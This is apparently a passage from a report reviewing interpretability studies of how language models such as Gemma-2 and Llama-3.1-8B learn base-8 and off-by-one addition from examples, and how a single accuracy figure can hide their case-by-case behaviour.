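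In the reverse test, the model saw all five examples, but the researchers replaced the outputs of those three heads with averages over all values of *k*. Accuracy fell from 87% to 43%. Doing the same to three heads chosen at random from the other 30 almost never lowered accuracy by more than a point. The three heads matter, but the model could evidently still find *k* without them in about half the cases it had managed before. By contrast, removing six heads from Gemma-2 eliminated off-by-one addition.

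The three heads store *k* in a form suited to base 10. Almost all the information about *k* lies in six independent directions of each head's activity. Four of them follow cycles with lengths of 2, 5 and 10. These identify the last digit, since a cycle of length 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23. The other two follow longer cycles and give the approximate size of *k*.

The heads are also earlier in the network, in layers 13 and 15 of 32, whereas Ye and colleagues' function induction heads are in layers 23 to 26 of the closely related Llama-3 8B. This makes sense, because a model can add *k* to a number in the prompt as soon as it has inferred *k*, but it can change a sum only after computing it.

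Hu and colleagues also traced how the examples combine. The heads drew mainly on each example's answer, where they extracted the difference between output and input. When all the examples shared the same *k*, signals from different examples tended to vary in opposite directions. The researchers interpreted this as self-correction, in which later examples compensate for errors in what the model took from earlier ones. When the examples had different values of *k*, each contributed its own value. For a model that starts from the ordinary sum, a base-8 prompt resembles one with different values of *k*, because 25+16=43 adds 2 to the ordinary sum and 60+16=76 adds 0.

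### The same heads in base 8

Ye and colleagues also tested whether the six function induction heads mattered when Gemma-2 had to add a number other than 1 to each sum, give the letter after the correct one in multiple-choice questions, replace each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet, or add in base 8. In all four tasks, replacing the heads' outputs lowered accuracy and shifted the model back towards the usual version of the task. Accuracy was still 12% on the multiple-choice task and 36% on the alphabet task, but it fell almost to zero when the researchers also replaced the outputs of the three weaker heads.

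Each of these changes can be made by shifting the usual answer a short way along a fixed sequence of numbers or letters, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of change, such as swapping the knights and bishops in chess.

The prompts in the base-8 test contained 32 solved sums and did not mention a base. Every answer had two digits, so the test could not show whether Gemma-2 would use GPT-4's "always add 22" rule on other sums.

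Ye and colleagues' guess, mentioned earlier, was that the model adds in base 10 and then corrects the result. They suggested that its early layers do the adding and the function induction heads the correcting. To see when Gemma-2 makes the correction, they gave it 100 prompts for each of three cases:

| Last digits total | Example | Change needed | Changed neither digit | Changed units only | Changed tens only | Changed both | Correct |
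|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 60+16: 76 stays 76 | None | 93 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 93% |
| 8 or 9 | 13+35: 48 becomes 50 | Both digits | 68 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16% |
| 10 or more | 25+16: 41 becomes 43 | Units only | 83 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14% |

The last row accounts for 97 of the 100 prompts, and the paper does not explain the other three. When the researchers replaced the six heads' outputs, Gemma-2 changed neither digit in any of the 300 prompts.

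In the first row, Gemma-2 over-generalised by changing 7 answers that were already right, as a model would by answering 78 instead of 76 to 60+16. It under-generalised much more often, leaving the base-10 answer unchanged in 68 prompts where both digits had to change and in 83 where only the units digit did.

In the middle row, Gemma-2 changed the tens digit in 32 prompts but corrected the units digit in only half of them. In the other half, it made the kind of error that would give 58 for 13+35. Because it writes the tens digit first, it had in effect carried the 1 and then failed to reduce the units. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), a study of ordinary base-10 addition, may help explain this. It found that the circuits for different digit positions work largely independently, and suggests that separate mechanisms handle carrying. If base 8 is similar, getting from the base-10 answer, 48, to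 the base-8 answer, 50, takes two separate changes, and a model can make one without the other.

The examples never contain an 8 or a 9, but Gemma-2 also did not use this clue. In the middle row, it left the units unchanged in 84 of 100 prompts, and each of those answers ended in an 8 or a 9.

### What average accuracy hides

Gemma-2's performance would look respectable if reported as a single accuracy figure. There are 1,176 ordered pairs of two-digit base-8 numbers with a two-digit sum. The table below, calculated for this report, combines the number of pairs in each case with Gemma-2's accuracy on them.

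| Last digits total | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Gemma-2 correct | Ordinary addition correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 756 | 64.3% | 93% | 100% |
| 8 or 9 | 195 | 16.6% | 16% | 0% |
| 10 or more | 225 | 19.1% | 14% | 0% |
| All | 1,176 | 100% | 65.1% | 64.3% |

Gemma-2 would get about 65.1% of these sums right, less than a percentage point above a model that always gave the base-10 answer. It gains 5.3 points on sums where the base-10 answer needs changing and loses 4.5 by changing base-10 answers that were already right. With only 100 prompts per case, the standard error is about two points, too large to tell whether Gemma-2 did better or worse than base-10 addition.

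The calculation assumes that every pair is equally likely and that the accuracy in each case would hold for randomly chosen sums. Including one-digit numbers changes the results little. Ordinary addition would be right for 62% of the pairs and Gemma-2 for 63%.

The mix of sums affects the score much more, even when the model's behaviour stays the same. With equal numbers of sums from each case, Gemma-2 would score 41%, and ordinary addition would score 33%. If the test left out sums with no carry, as Wu and colleagues' test did, Gemma-2 would score about 15%.

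Ye and colleagues show Gemma-2's overall base-8 accuracy in a bar chart but do not state it in the text. For bases 6 to 9, they drew a line at the accuracy the model achieved when its examples were ordinary sums. This is the right comparison, and for uniformly chosen base-8 sums the line should be at about 64%.

The case-by-case results are harder to reconcile with the researchers' statement that replacing the heads significantly reduced accuracy in all four tasks. For uniformly chosen base-8 sums, those results imply a fall of less than one percentage point. Even if every sum needed a change, accuracy could fall by at most 16 points, because Gemma-2 initially got only 14% to 16% of such sums right. The researchers drew new prompts for the case-by-case test, so the two sets of results need not agree exactly. Still, the heads' effect on accuracy is much smaller in base-8 addition than in off-by-one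 addition, where replacing them reduced accuracy from 86% to 0%.

The better evidence that the heads are involved in base 8 is that all of Gemma-2's changes, both right and wrong, disappeared when the heads' outputs were replaced with outputs from prompts with ordinary sums. But the same heads seem to reinforce the usual answer during ordinary addition, so the replacement outputs may themselves have restored that answer. The researchers ruled out this explanation for off-by-one addition by setting the heads' outputs to zero, but they did not report that check for base 8.

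### A shortcut, or the right method without its conditions

Ye and colleagues described models as reusing existing mechanisms as shortcuts. On this reading, Gemma-2 has a mechanism for shifting answers and applies it to base 8, where a uniform shift is the wrong rule. They also offered a more charitable interpretation, in which base-8 addition has three steps: add as usual, decide whether the sum needs a correction, and correct it. Gemma-2 could then infer one unfamiliar step from examples but perhaps not two, so it would learn how to correct the sum but not when to do so.

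A model that adds in base 10 and then corrects the result would get every one of these sums right if it had learned when to correct, so the method is not in itself a shortcut.

The error counts are some evidence that Gemma-2 had partly learned a condition for shifting its answers. If the shifts did not depend on the digits, they should have been equally common in all three cases. The model shifted 7 answers out of 100 when the last digits totalled seven or less and 32 when they totalled eight or nine, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

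But when the last digits added up to ten or more, changes occurred only 14 to 17 times, less often than for totals of eight or nine, so Gemma-2 had not simply learned to make a change whenever the last digits reach eight. It may have been reacting to the unfamiliar 8 or 9 at the end of the ordinary answer. This is only a guess, and it does not explain why the model so often changed the tens digit and kept the 8 or 9.

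The examples may give the model conflicting evidence about whether to add 2. If Ye and colleagues drew them uniformly from all the pairs with two-digit answers, about 11 of the 32 in a typical prompt required adding 2, and the other 21 required no change. If each example contributes its own change, as in Hu and colleagues' prompts with several values of *k*, adding up the contributions would give a mixture dominated by "no change", which would not indicate which sums need the 2.

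*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a 2026 study of simple tasks, found that models build their understanding of a task roughly by adding a small signal from each example. They give more weight to examples that clearly reveal the task than to ambiguous ones. In base 8, that should favour 25+16=43 over 60+16=76, which is correct in both base 8 and base 10. But this extra weight would only strengthen the tendency to add 2 to every base-10 answer. To get base 8 right, a model has to give more weight to carrying examples when the new sum carries, and less when it doesn't.

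In a small experiment, Ye and colleagues found an extreme form of blending in three-layer networks trained from scratch. Each training prompt contained five examples, with half the prompts showing ordinary addition and half showing off-by-two addition. The networks got only 16.0% of the ordinary sums and 10.6% of the off-by-two sums right, but 75.7% when the examples showed off-by-one addition, which was not in the training data. They seem to have averaged the two tasks instead of identifying which one the prompt contained. Gemma-2 is far more capable, since it can distinguish ordinary from off-by-one prompts, but in base 8 it would have to make a similar distinction within a single prompt.

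Gemma-2's most common mistake was to give the base-10 answer unchanged, which it did in three-quarters of the prompts where that answer needed changing. This looks more like a failure to switch out of base 10 than a wrong rule for base 8, and neither a shortcut nor a half-learned condition explains it. Either could explain the smaller number of answers that Gemma-2 did change.

Varying the number of examples could help show whether Gemma-2 is gradually learning the condition or only becoming more likely to add 2. If it is learning the condition, more examples should lead it to change more answers when the last digits add up to eight or more, but not when they add up to less. Otherwise, unnecessary changes should increase too. The researchers could also test their proposed program more directly. They wrote it as one possible algorithm, and although it gives the right answers, they did not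 look for a component in the model that checks whether the last digits add up to at least eight.

### Adding months in base 10

The closest later work studies months, weekdays and hours, which also require a conditional correction. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 in base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle, rather than moving around that circle to find the answer.

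The researchers showed this by moving the network's internal representation of a sum from one prompt to another. When they inserted the representation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model output February. It tended to output 14 when they inserted the representation from the question about August into an ordinary addition. Sometimes it output 114, perhaps because the network does not track hundreds when working with months.

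The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, do much of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. Like the heads in Hu and colleagues' study, these neurons use cycles that suit base 10, with lengths such as 2, 5 and 10, even when the answer is a month.

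For offsets of up to one full cycle, Llama-3.1-8B was right 82% of the time on months, 92% on weekdays and 97% on hours. Most of its errors came on questions where the count passes the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. The ordinary sum then needs a correction, just as a base-8 sum does when a column carries. Among the months questions that the model answered wrongly, including harder ones with longer offsets, the transferred sum was still correct in 63% of tests, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

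Llama-3.1-8B, another model, also adds in base 10 before adapting the answer to a different system, which makes the first half of Ye and colleagues' proposal for base 8 more plausible. The support for the second half is weaker, because Llama-3.1-8B knew the order of the months from its training and did not have to infer a rule from examples, and because Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how it converts 14 to February.
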